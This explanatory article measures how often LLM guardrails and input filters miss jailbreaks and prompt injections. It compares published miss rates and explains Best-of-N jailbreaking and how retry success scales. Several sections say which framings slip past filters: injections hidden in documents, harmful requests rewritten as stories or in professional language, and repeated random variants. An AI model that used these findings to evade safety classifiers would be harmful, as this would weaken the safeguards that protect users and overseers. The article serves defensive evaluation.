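# Residual Failure Rates of LLM Input Filters and Guardrails on Rare Inputs

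## What is the residual failure rate of an LLM filter?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to answer written requests. Chatbots, coding tools and agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as sorting mail) run on LLMs. Developers train LLMs to refuse dangerous requests, but the training fails often enough that they also add a guardrail, or filter, which runs outside or alongside the model and blocks or flags unsafe inputs or outputs.

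The residual failure rate is the probability that a harmful case gets past the guardrail, for a stated distribution of inputs. The distribution is easy to leave out, but a rate means very little without it.

The two harms that matter most here are jailbreaks and data leakage. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Data leakage happens when private or protected information reaches someone who should not have it. A user can try to extract the information directly, or an outsider can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or email, to redirect it from its user's task. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 18,363 injection attempts for testing filters, about 13% of which aim to extract protected content.

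### One message through a deployed system

Suppose a user sends a request to a chatbot that has an input filter and an output filter. The input filter scores the message first. If the score is too high, the model never receives the message, and the user gets either a refusal or an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the second approach for Claude Fable 5. If the message passes, the model may still refuse. If it answers, the output filter checks the answer.

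Many chatbots display text while the model is still writing, so an output filter often has to work on unfinished sentences. The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score crosses a limit. The cutoff can fail even when the filter works. During testing, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the text.

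The message can therefore end in four ways: the input filter blocks it, the model refuses, the output filter blocks the answer, or the answer reaches the user.

For data leakage, the position of the filter matters. *NeuroFilter* (2026) proposes protecting private data held by agents by checking the input, partly because this stops an attack before the agent uses any computation on a response. But a model can also disclose a phone number in reply to an innocent question, where an input filter has nothing to catch. Only a check on the output, or a step that strips personal details from the text, can help in that case.

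### Kinds of filter

The simplest filters are pattern rules, which block any input that matches a listed keyword or text template. They take little compute and behave predictably, but they are weak. Shire and Kim wrote a set of these rules for prompt injection as a baseline. It caught 3.5% of the injections in their main test but flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts that discussed security.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples of safe and unsafe text, and it is usually much smaller than the model it protects. It never receives the written policy behind the labels and has to infer it from the examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Alternatively, a language model can be given the policy along with the message and asked to classify the message. Engineers often call this an LLM judge, a name also used for the person or model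 that grades responses in a test. They can change an LLM judge's policy by editing a document, without retraining the model. This approach takes more time and computation than a trained classifier, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

A probe is a small model that reads the protected model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, a probe costs almost nothing to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

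Companies combine these. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a slower trained classifier.

### Counting the errors

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested Jev as an input filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Jev is a model that answers a question written by the developer with a probability. Here the question was whether a prompt is harmful, and they blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more.

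| | Filter blocked | Filter passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 698 | 22 | 720 |
| Safe prompts | 24 | 226 | 250 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the filter passes, here 22 of 720, or 3.1%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks, here 24 of 250, or 9.6%. Much of the literature calls these the false negative rate and the false positive rate.

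Each rate is calculated from one row of the table. The "blocked" column gives the proportion of blocks that were mistakes (24 of 722), which depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. Shire and Kim calculated that 89% of their best detector's blocks are correct when one message in ten is an attack, but 7% are when one in a thousand is. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second it receives far more harmless messages for each attack.

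Of the 22 harmful prompts that the filter missed, Qwen refused 5 and answered 17, so 2.4% of all the harmful prompts got an answer. This figure probably overstates the harm, because a prompt counted as answered whenever a keyword check found no refusal. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 34 were actually harmful.

The filter blocks inputs that score above a chosen threshold, in this case 0.5. In another configuration, Cognetti and Krishnamachari blocked prompts outright only at scores of 0.9 or higher. Input blocking then stopped 661 of the harmful prompts and one safe prompt. The input filter's miss rate rose from 3.1% to 8.2% and its false alarm rate fell from 9.6% to 0.4%, although the filter itself had not changed.

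The table also depends on a less visible choice about what to label harmful. Anthropic deliberately sets the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5 to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a "safety margin". Whether blocking one of them counts as an error depends on whether one asks the user or the company. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company changed which biology requests the filter should catch and retrained it to match, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Leakage has the same problem. Shire and Kim count attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions as attacks, but Anthropic publishes Claude's hidden instructions and does not try to stop people extracting them.

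### Every rate belongs to an input distribution

An input distribution is a population of inputs together with their frequencies. The distribution behind the 3.1% above was 520 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of mostly blunt harmful requests, and 200 from XSTest, which contrasts unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them. Jev missed 3 of the AdvBench prompts (0.6%) and 19 of the XSTest prompts (9.5%). At those rates, the same filter at the same threshold would have missed about 7% of a set with 200 AdvBench prompts and 520 XSTest prompts.

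Kramár and colleagues selected for further study a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, and its miss rate varied widely with the type of attack. The team fixed the probe's threshold before testing. It raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless questions about security. It missed 8.6% of short attack requests that security experts had collected, but only 2.4% when those requests were wrapped in published jailbreaks, perhaps because the wrapping itself looks abnormal. It missed 26% of conversations that turn malicious over several turns and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

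The 42% figure comes from a test set that the team calls "adaptive". Properly, an adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on the target's responses, but the final version of this set used a single rewrite with no feedback. The team had also tried a version with feedback, which did not do significantly better. A single attempt at disguise was therefore enough to raise the miss rate fivefold.

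Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a filter was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. It affects even the simplest production figure, the share of traffic blocked. Cunningham and colleagues set one filter's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the filter refused 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

A company can count the messages its filter blocks, but measuring the miss rate on live traffic is much harder because someone would have to find the harmful messages among all the unflagged ones. Published miss rates therefore come almost entirely from test sets, where the messages are already labeled.

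### The chance of harm per message

For a system in use, the miss rate is one factor of three:

P(harm) = P(input is harmful) × P(filter passes it, given that it is harmful) × P(model complies, given that it is harmful and passed)

If there is an output filter, the last factor covers only answers that get past it as well.

In a hypothetical example, one message in 2,000 is harmful, the filter misses 3% of those, and the model complies with 20% of the harmful messages it receives. This gives 0.0005 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.000003, or three harmful answers per million messages. A service that handles ten million messages a day would produce about 30 harmful answers daily. If the people sending harmful messages learn to disguise them and the miss rate rises to 42%, the daily figure becomes 420, even though the share of harmful messages and the model are unchanged.

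The formula uses the model's compliance rate on harmful requests that pass the filter, rather than on all harmful requests, because the ones that pass are not typical. A disguise that gets a request past the filter may also make the model more likely to comply, or it may garble the request so badly that the answer is useless. In the Jev experiment, Qwen answered 73% of all the harmful prompts when it had no filter, and 17 of the 22 (77%) that got past one. That difference is small, but 22 prompts are too few to support a general conclusion.

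Researchers also use "attack success rate" for two measures that are not comparable. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if it gets past the filter, whatever the model does next. Others count only attacks that end in a harmful response.

The product gives the risk from a message drawn at random from the traffic, so it also does not describe a determined individual who rewrites one request until it works. For that person, the useful measure is how many attempts or hours success takes, which a low P(harm) does not determine.

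### Rare inputs and rare responses

A failure can be rare because the input that causes it is rare. It can also be rare when the input is common, because a language model normally picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so its answers to the same prompt can vary and only a few may be harmful.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, have a measure for rare responses. The elicitation probability of an input x is the chance that one sampled response to x shows the unwanted behaviour:

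p(x) = P(response shows the behaviour | input is x)

They found many inputs for which p(x) is below 1% but not zero, including jailbreak attempts that the model nearly always refuses. The average failure rate over a population of inputs is the average of p(x), which doesn't show whether a few inputs always fail or many inputs rarely fail. Suppose that one prompt in a set of 10,000 always produces a harmful answer and the rest never do. In a second set of 10,000, each prompt produces a harmful answer on one in 10,000 attempts. The average failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for both sets, and a tester who sends every prompt once should expect about one failure from either. The tester could distinguish the sets by resending the prompt that failed, which would fail again in the first set but almost certainly not in the second.

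A trained classifier or a probe gives the same text practically the same score every time, so a message that gets past such an input filter once will get past it again. The randomness between attempts comes mostly from the model, which writes a new response each time and so gives the output filter a new text to score.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much responses vary by giving 876 harmful prompts to four open models, with no filter, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). A grading model marked each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one mark across the 20 runs.

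This is a lot of instability, but it is less alarming than it sounds, because a shift from refusal to partial help counts as a change and some changes were noise in the grading. Much of the instability also occurred in requests for copyrighted text, where the models seemed inconsistent about whether there was anything to refuse. Responses to prompts about self-harm hardly varied. Still, a single response per prompt is a poor guide to p(x). For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models, a single response at the highest temperature agreed with the majority verdict only 90% of the time.

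## How often do current filters miss harmful inputs?

Measured miss rates range from under 1% to 100%, depending on the filter and the test set. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available guardrail models on 1,445 English prompts (935 harmful and 510 harmless) from 21 categories. It excluded commercial filters because their terms of service restrict such testing.

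| Filter | Harmful prompts not blocked | Harmless prompts not passed | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 18.0% | 8.8% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 22.0% | 8.2% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 22.9% | 12.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 42.4% | 35.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 50.1% | 34.3% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
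| ShieldGemma-2B | 55.1% | 5.7% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 55.2% | 10.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 67.8% | 4.1% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 78.2% | 2.7% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 95.5% | 0.6% | – | – |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best, with 85.3% of its verdicts correct, and it still missed almost one harmful prompt in five.

The first two columns count every wrong answer, including output that the scoring program could not read as a verdict, which matters for some of the weaker filters. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B explicitly passed only 12.5% of the harmful prompts but gave no readable verdict on about 38%. Its miss rate is 12.5% if the system blocks prompts with unreadable verdicts and 50% if it lets them through. In about 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would, and some of those answers contained the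 harmful material itself.

### Public prompts and new ones

The table's 1,300 public prompts came from published collections, which the filters' developers could have used in training. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, and many of them place a harmful aim in a professional setting, such as a security audit or a research project. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

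These accuracy figures combine harmful and harmless prompts in different proportions. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. The drop in accuracy remains when only harmful prompts are counted. Based on the totals, we can estimate that Qwen3Guard missed 9% to 10% of the harmful public prompts and 64% to 71% of the harmful new ones, depending on how many of the 10 harmless new prompts it classified correctly.

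With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, which is small next to a drop of 57. The content of the new prompts is a bigger worry. Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to get through, and some are hard to call harmful on their own. In one published example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. A company's help desk should be wary of that message, but a general chatbot has no such database to give away, so passing the message is arguably the correct result. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but that doesn't settle whether a filter with no context should block such a message.

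### Why a random split flatters a filter

Young could not check what the ten filters had been trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, avoided this problem by training new filters, which were probes on the activations of open language models. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and ordinary text.

Researchers usually test such a filter by shuffling all the prompts together, training on most of them and testing on the rest. The test prompts are new to the filter, but they come from the same datasets as the training prompts. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, researchers instead train the filter on all the datasets but one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each dataset in turn.

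Fomin compared the two methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. For probes on three other models, AUC was between 0.080 and 0.165 lower with whole datasets left out.

Random splits overstate a filter's performance because each dataset has its own format, length and vocabulary. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a filter could classify their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset, without detecting attacks. Prompts that looked like emails from the Enron archive, for instance, were always harmless. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify each prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

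The model can therefore use dataset fingerprints as a shortcut, but it is less clear that this causes the whole gap. When Fomin removed the 14 features that looked most like dataset fingerprints, AUC barely changed. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. Fomin attributes this to a partial overlap inside the model between the signals for "this dataset" and "this is an attack", which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other.

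The average also hides large differences between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe missed 9% of AdvBench and 57% of HarmBench. Both are collections of harmful requests, and the probe was tested on each without having been trained on it. It missed 1% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks planted in the results of an agent's tools, while the same method applied to a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, missed every InjecAgent attack. False alarms ranged from 0.4% on a set of ordinary instructions to 17% on the Enron emails.

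### One filter on several test sets

Off-the-shelf filters vary as much in performance as Fomin's probes. In Fomin's tests, ProtectAI's injection detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts and caught 8% of indirect injections, which arrive in material such as an email. It caught none of the plainly harmful requests, which it isn't meant to detect. A detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of the harmful requests and nearly every injection, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

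ProtectAI's detector caught 86% of injections on Shire and Kim's main test set and wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless prompts, so the 8% would be a poor summary of its performance.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B shows a similar spread. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested it on a curated set of policy violations and on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents. In the table below, the first three rows come from Fomin, the next two from *What Can Be Enforced?*, and the last from Young.

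| Test set for Llama Guard 3 8B | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 71.1% | 3.0% |
| Indirect injections | 72.6% | 3.0% |
| Curated policy violations | 15% | 9% |
| Injections against agents | 46% | 10% |
| Mixed set, mostly jailbreaks | 78.2% | 2.7% |

The differences between these numbers are consistent with Llama Guard's training to recognise harmful content, such as a request for a weapon. It detects plain requests well but misses many more when they are inside a jailbreak prompt. An injection that tells an agent to forward an email contains no harmful content of this kind, so the filter has little to recognise.

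An LLM judge's results also vary with the wording of its instructions. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of the instructions and tested each on 10,054 prompts, a mix of indirect injections and harmless text.

| Instructions to the judge | Injections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Adds three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
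| Casts the judge as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Most of the jump in detection to 93% came from the judge flagging emails indiscriminately. With the same instructions, it flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Wording can also make a judge more accurate, since just naming the threat doubled detection and cut false alarms.

Some filters are more sensitive to wording than others. When Young tried seven instruction templates on five guardrail models, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%, while Qwen3Guard's stayed within one point. Yet Qwen3Guard also had the largest drop on new prompts, so stable accuracy across templates is a poor predictor of how a filter will handle unfamiliar attacks.

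### What changes when only one condition changes

The comparisons so far mix several differences at once. Shire and Kim tried to separate them by testing seven injection detectors under one condition at a time. They used 2,070 injections in the same style as the training data, 405 injections with character-level disguises, 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, and 999 harmless prompts with altered formatting, such as added padding or a wrapper that imitates a tool's output. The table shows results for five of the detectors. They trained the first on their own data and used the others as released.

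| Detector | Missed, familiar style | Missed, disguised | False alarms, security talk | False alarms, altered format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on the benchmark | about 1% | 1% | 38% | 81% |
| ProtectAI | 14% | 9% | 22% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 6% | 3% | 80% | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 63% | 68% | 15% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 58% | 52% | 18% | 22% |

The disguises hardly raised the miss rate, and for some detectors it fell. This result is less informative for DeBERTa-v3 because its training data contained the same types of disguise.

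Changing the subject of the injections had a more uneven effect. Shire and Kim wrote 250 injections for each of four specialist fields. DistilBERT, another detector that they trained, missed under 1% of those in medicine, law and finance but 56.5% of those about computer code. The code figure had a standard deviation of 15 points across five training runs, but that variation is too small to explain the gap. A much simpler detector based on word counts missed only 8% of the same code injections. In law, both detectors wrongly flagged about a quarter of harmless texts.

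In this benchmark, distribution shift made filters block harmless text more often than it made them miss attacks, especially when the text had security vocabulary or an instruction-like form. The false alarm rates for altered formatting are a worst case, since Shire and Kim made those prompts from ones that already discussed security.

### Guarantees that depend on familiar data

Some recent filters come with a statistical guarantee on their miss rate. The developer tests the filter on a calibration set of labelled attacks and chooses a setting that, with probability at least 1 − δ, keeps the miss rate at or below a limit α. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this to LLM judges by searching for instructions that meet the guarantee. The guarantee assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

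Two papers tested safeguards on inputs that differed from their calibration data. *Conf-Guard* (2026) calibrated a detector of multi-message jailbreaks on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others. The guarantee mostly held but occasionally failed, depending on the underlying classifier. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) studied checks on agents' tool calls. With fixed thresholds, violations of the risk limit became more frequent as the new data differed more from the calibration data, and the certificate did not extend to sets of tools that were absent from calibration.

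*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found a related problem in tests of safety routers, which choose the model to answer each request. Evaluators often compare a router with the best single model, and some use the test results to pick that model, which a company choosing a model in advance cannot do. On the HELM Safety benchmark, with 44 models and 393 requests, this hindsight made the single model's harm rate look 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points lower under random splits, and 4.5 to 11.3 points lower when the test categories were missing from the training data. Routers are not filters, so these numbers don't measure miss rates. But choosing a filter's threshold or a judge's instructions on the test set gives the filter or judge the same kind of advantage, which may look negligible under random splits.

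### Confident misses

Many filters produce a score between 0 and 1 that developers read as the probability of an attack. A borderline miss is an attack that scores just below the threshold. A confident miss is an attack that scores close to zero, so the filter rates it as almost certainly safe.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured how confident filters are when they miss an attack. It tested ProtectAI's detector, two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and Qwen2.5-7B as an LLM judge. Biswas set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts and kept it fixed for every other test. The hidden attacks were instructions placed in emails and tables. Some inserted scams or misinformation. The others, called hijacks, made the model do something other than its task, such as answer in another language.

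| | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: standalone injections (263) | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Missed: hidden scams and misinformation (60) | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Missed: hidden hijacks (150) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Missed: jailbreaks (396) | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| False alarms: harmless documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

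Biswas measures confidence as the average of one minus the score over all missed attacks. This average was between 0.99 and 1.00 everywhere, but for the three dedicated detectors it could not have fallen below 0.97, because their thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028 and any attack they missed scored below the threshold. The better evidence is that missed attacks scored about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, 2 to 30 times below the threshold. Nearly all the misses seem to have been confident, so the miss rates in the table also give a fair estimate of how often confident misses occurred.

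Confident misses are harder to fix than borderline ones, though they do no more damage if the application simply blocks or passes each message. Slightly lowering the threshold would catch borderline attacks, as would sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer or a slower model, but an attack that scores 0.001 gets past both. A standard check of the scores may also miss the problem because harmless messages dominate the average. For the larger Prompt Guard on hidden scams and misinformation, the average gap between scores and reality was 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 over the attacks alone.

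Biswas also tried setting the thresholds on the harmless documents, again allowing 1% false alarms. The three dedicated detectors then missed between 68% and 100% of the hidden attacks, because their scores for attacks and harmless documents overlapped too much. The judge's missed attacks also scored near zero, but it ranked hijacks above harmless documents 91% of the time, so a threshold chosen for documents could catch many of them. A near-zero score therefore suggests that changing the threshold won't help, but doesn't prove it.

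Many of these misses would have caused harm. Biswas ran the hidden attacks on a small open model with no other defence, and 41% of them succeeded. ProtectAI's detector had missed 64% of the successful attacks. Attacks that the detectors missed succeeded on the model about as often as those they caught.

### Which inputs do filters miss most?

The clearest weakness of current filters is in catching attacks hidden in documents. In the tests by Fomin and Biswas, most filters missed more than half of these attacks, often while catching most direct requests or jailbreaks. To find out why, Biswas placed the same harmlessly worded instructions in different surroundings. ProtectAI's detector gave them an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 when they were inside a document. Length did not cause the drop, since the average score was 0.60 with 600 characters of neutral padding and 0.007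 with the same amount of coherent, harmless text. Prompt Guard scored the instructions near zero in every setting, apparently because it responds to harmful wording and they had none.

Some of the reported misses on indirect text may be correct decisions. Fomin's largest injection dataset was BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables. Biswas used the same source but removed several categories because they contained requests, such as recommending a book, that a filter is arguably right to pass. But an email that makes an assistant do anything its user didn't ask for is an injection by definition.

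These studies provide little evidence about long text. The longest document with a hidden attack in Biswas's test was 206 tokens, a few paragraphs at most. Young and Shire and Kim used only single messages. The best evidence so far comes from Google's cyberattack probe, which missed conversations that turn malicious over several turns far more often than it missed short requests.

Filters miss far more harmful requests when the framing is unfamiliar. Across Young's ten filters, 87% of verdicts on harmful prompts in corporate language let the prompt through, against 8% to 24% for the categories of JailbreakBench, a public set of direct requests. There were only 28 corporate prompts, and they have the labelling problem described above. Google's probe gives cleaner evidence, because its miss rate rose sharply on requests rewritten as stories.

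The language of an attack has had a fairly small effect on whether filters catch it. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compared the verdicts of filters for agents across languages. Among six small filters, the share of verdicts that changed with language exceeded the share that changed in a control condition by 0.8 percentage points for French, 2.5 for Turkish and 3.2 for Amharic. But many of those changes cancelled out. For five general-purpose filters, the share of attacks caught fell by only about one point on average, and by about as much in common languages as in rare ones. One filter accounted for most of the loss, dropping by 5.5 points in the rarest languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), an international exercise, found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, although it tested the models' own responses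 rather than separate filters.

### Contamination or real difficulty?

A test set is contaminated if a filter was trained on its prompts. The filter can then score well by memorizing them, but its accuracy will fall on new prompts. Young suspects this happened with Qwen3Guard but cannot prove it without the filter's training data.

Nine filters scored between 51% and 91% on the public prompts and between 24% and 51% on the new ones, and those with the highest public scores fell furthest. Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could the difficulty of the new prompts. If the new prompts are hard for every filter, the filters with the highest public scores have the furthest to fall.

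In Fomin's experiment on six datasets with official test splits, a filter's accuracy was 1 to 25 points higher when it had trained on other prompts from the same dataset, even though none of the test prompts were in its training data. The comparison is rough because the two accuracy figures come from different samples. Still, even the largest gain is less than half of Qwen3Guard's drop, so familiarity with the source probably explains only part of that drop.

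There is also direct evidence that some inputs are harder for filters to detect. Fomin's probe missed 9% of AdvBench and 57% of HarmBench when each dataset was left out of training, so it could not have memorized either. Biswas tested ProtectAI's detector on the same instructions with different surrounding text. Padding raised the detector's score, while a coherent document reduced it almost to zero. If the detector were relying on memory, padding should have disrupted it about as much as the document did.

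Difficulty is therefore the better explanation for the failures on attacks hidden in documents. The question is still open for Young's new prompts, because they are also more indirect and less clearly harmful than the public ones. A fairer test would use newly written prompts that match the public ones in topic and bluntness. If Qwen3Guard failed on those too, contamination would be a much more likely cause than difficulty.

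## Why does a low average failure rate still allow jailbreaks?

Even a filter that rarely fails will let something harmful through if it receives enough harmful messages. Suppose each harmful message has the same probability p of getting through, and the result for one message has no effect on the next. The filter stops one message with probability 1 − p and stops n messages in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so

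P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, which is far below the miss rates of current filters, a million harmful messages would produce one failure on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. A billion would produce 1,000 on average, and at least one failure would be practically certain. The hypothetical service described earlier, with 5,000 harmful messages a day, would receive a million in 200 days.

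This calculation covers all of a company's traffic. A single attacker's chance of getting one particular request answered also depends on how the failures are spread across inputs.

### Two filters with the same average

Two hypothetical filters each let through 1% of harmful inputs. The "even" filter gives any harmful input a 1% chance of passing each time it is submitted. The "patchy" filter always passes a fixed 1% of harmful inputs and always blocks the rest.

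If an attacker picks one harmful input at random and sends it 100 times, the chance that at least one attempt gets past the even filter is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The chance for the patchy filter is 1%, because every retry gives the same result as the first attempt. If the attacker instead sends 100 different inputs picked at random, the chance is 63% for both filters, because each input has a 1% chance of getting past either one.

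Once an attacker finds an input that works, the patchy filter is worse than the even one. An input that got past the even filter has only a 1% chance of doing so again, while one that got past the patchy filter will work every time, for anyone, until the developer changes the filter. The attacker can post it online for others to use. The patchy filter's 1% miss rate holds only while harmful traffic resembles a random sample of harmful inputs. If every attacker copies the input that works, the miss rate in use approaches 100%.

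Real systems often combine the two, with a classifier or probe that misses some inputs in front of a model whose responses vary. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how reliably successful jailbreaks work again on models with no separate filter. They took prompts that had succeeded once and sent each one 100 more times. At a temperature of 1, the text prompts succeeded about 30% of the time on average. At a temperature of 0, where a model picks the most likely token, most prompts either kept working or kept failing. A prompt that works 30% of the time is still worth sharing, because it takes only three or four attempts on average to succeed.

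### Failure probabilities that vary between inputs

Published results usually fall between the even and patchy extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. If failures were perfectly patchy and the attacker only repeated the same text, both would be 4.7%.

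The cumulative success rate of attacks also flattens for the later Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the cumulative rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate without safeguards would have passed 99.9% after 36 attempts.

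A simple way to model this is to let the failure probability p vary between inputs according to a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Its density is

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. That is, B(a, b) is the integral of p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) from 0 to 1.

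For an input with failure probability p, the filter stops all N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. To average this over inputs, multiply it by the density and integrate. The extra factor just raises the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the integral is B(a, b + N)/B(a, b). The chance of success within N attempts on a randomly chosen input is therefore

P(success within N) = 1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

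To see what happens as N grows, write the remaining share with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions:

B(a, b + N) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)]

The first bracket doesn't depend on N, and the second is close to N^(−a) for large N, so the share of inputs that still haven't got through shrinks roughly as N^(−a), which is a power law. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the remaining share by 90% if a is 1, but by only about 20% if a is 0.1.

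The slowdown occurs because each failed attempt is evidence that the input is one of the hard ones. After j failed attempts with the same input, the chance that the next one succeeds is a/(a + b + j), which falls as j rises even though the input itself has not changed.

The table applies the formula to four filters that all let through 1% of harmful inputs on the first attempt.

| How failure probability varies between inputs | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
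|---|---|---|---|
| Same 1% for every input (even) | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Beta, a = 1, b = 99 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Beta, a = 0.1, b = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 50% |
| 1% always pass, 99% never do (patchy) | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A Beta distribution also comes closer to the Opus 4.5 results than equal chances do. With a mean of 4.7% and a = 0.4, it gives 28% after ten attempts and 65% after 100.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

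Hughes and colleagues popularized this kind of curve with Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker makes random surface changes to a harmful request and tries new versions until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. They tested it on 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 versions of each, and checked the apparent successes by hand.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. The attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 altered versions of each request, and on 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the success rate within 10,000 versions was 89%. Those models are two years old, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but the shape of the curve has held up better. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of N, the number of versions tried, for text, images and audio. When the success rate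 is high, this is nearly the same as the N^(−a) law, because −log(1 − x) is close to x when x, the share of requests still refused, is small. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate at 7,200 or 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

The power law was puzzling at first because, for any single request with a fixed success probability, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data and found exponential curves for the individual requests. The average across requests falls more slowly because the easy requests succeed early, leaving those with tiny success probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law exactly when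 the density of success probabilities follows one near zero. The Beta density meets this condition because it behaves like p^(a−1) near zero.

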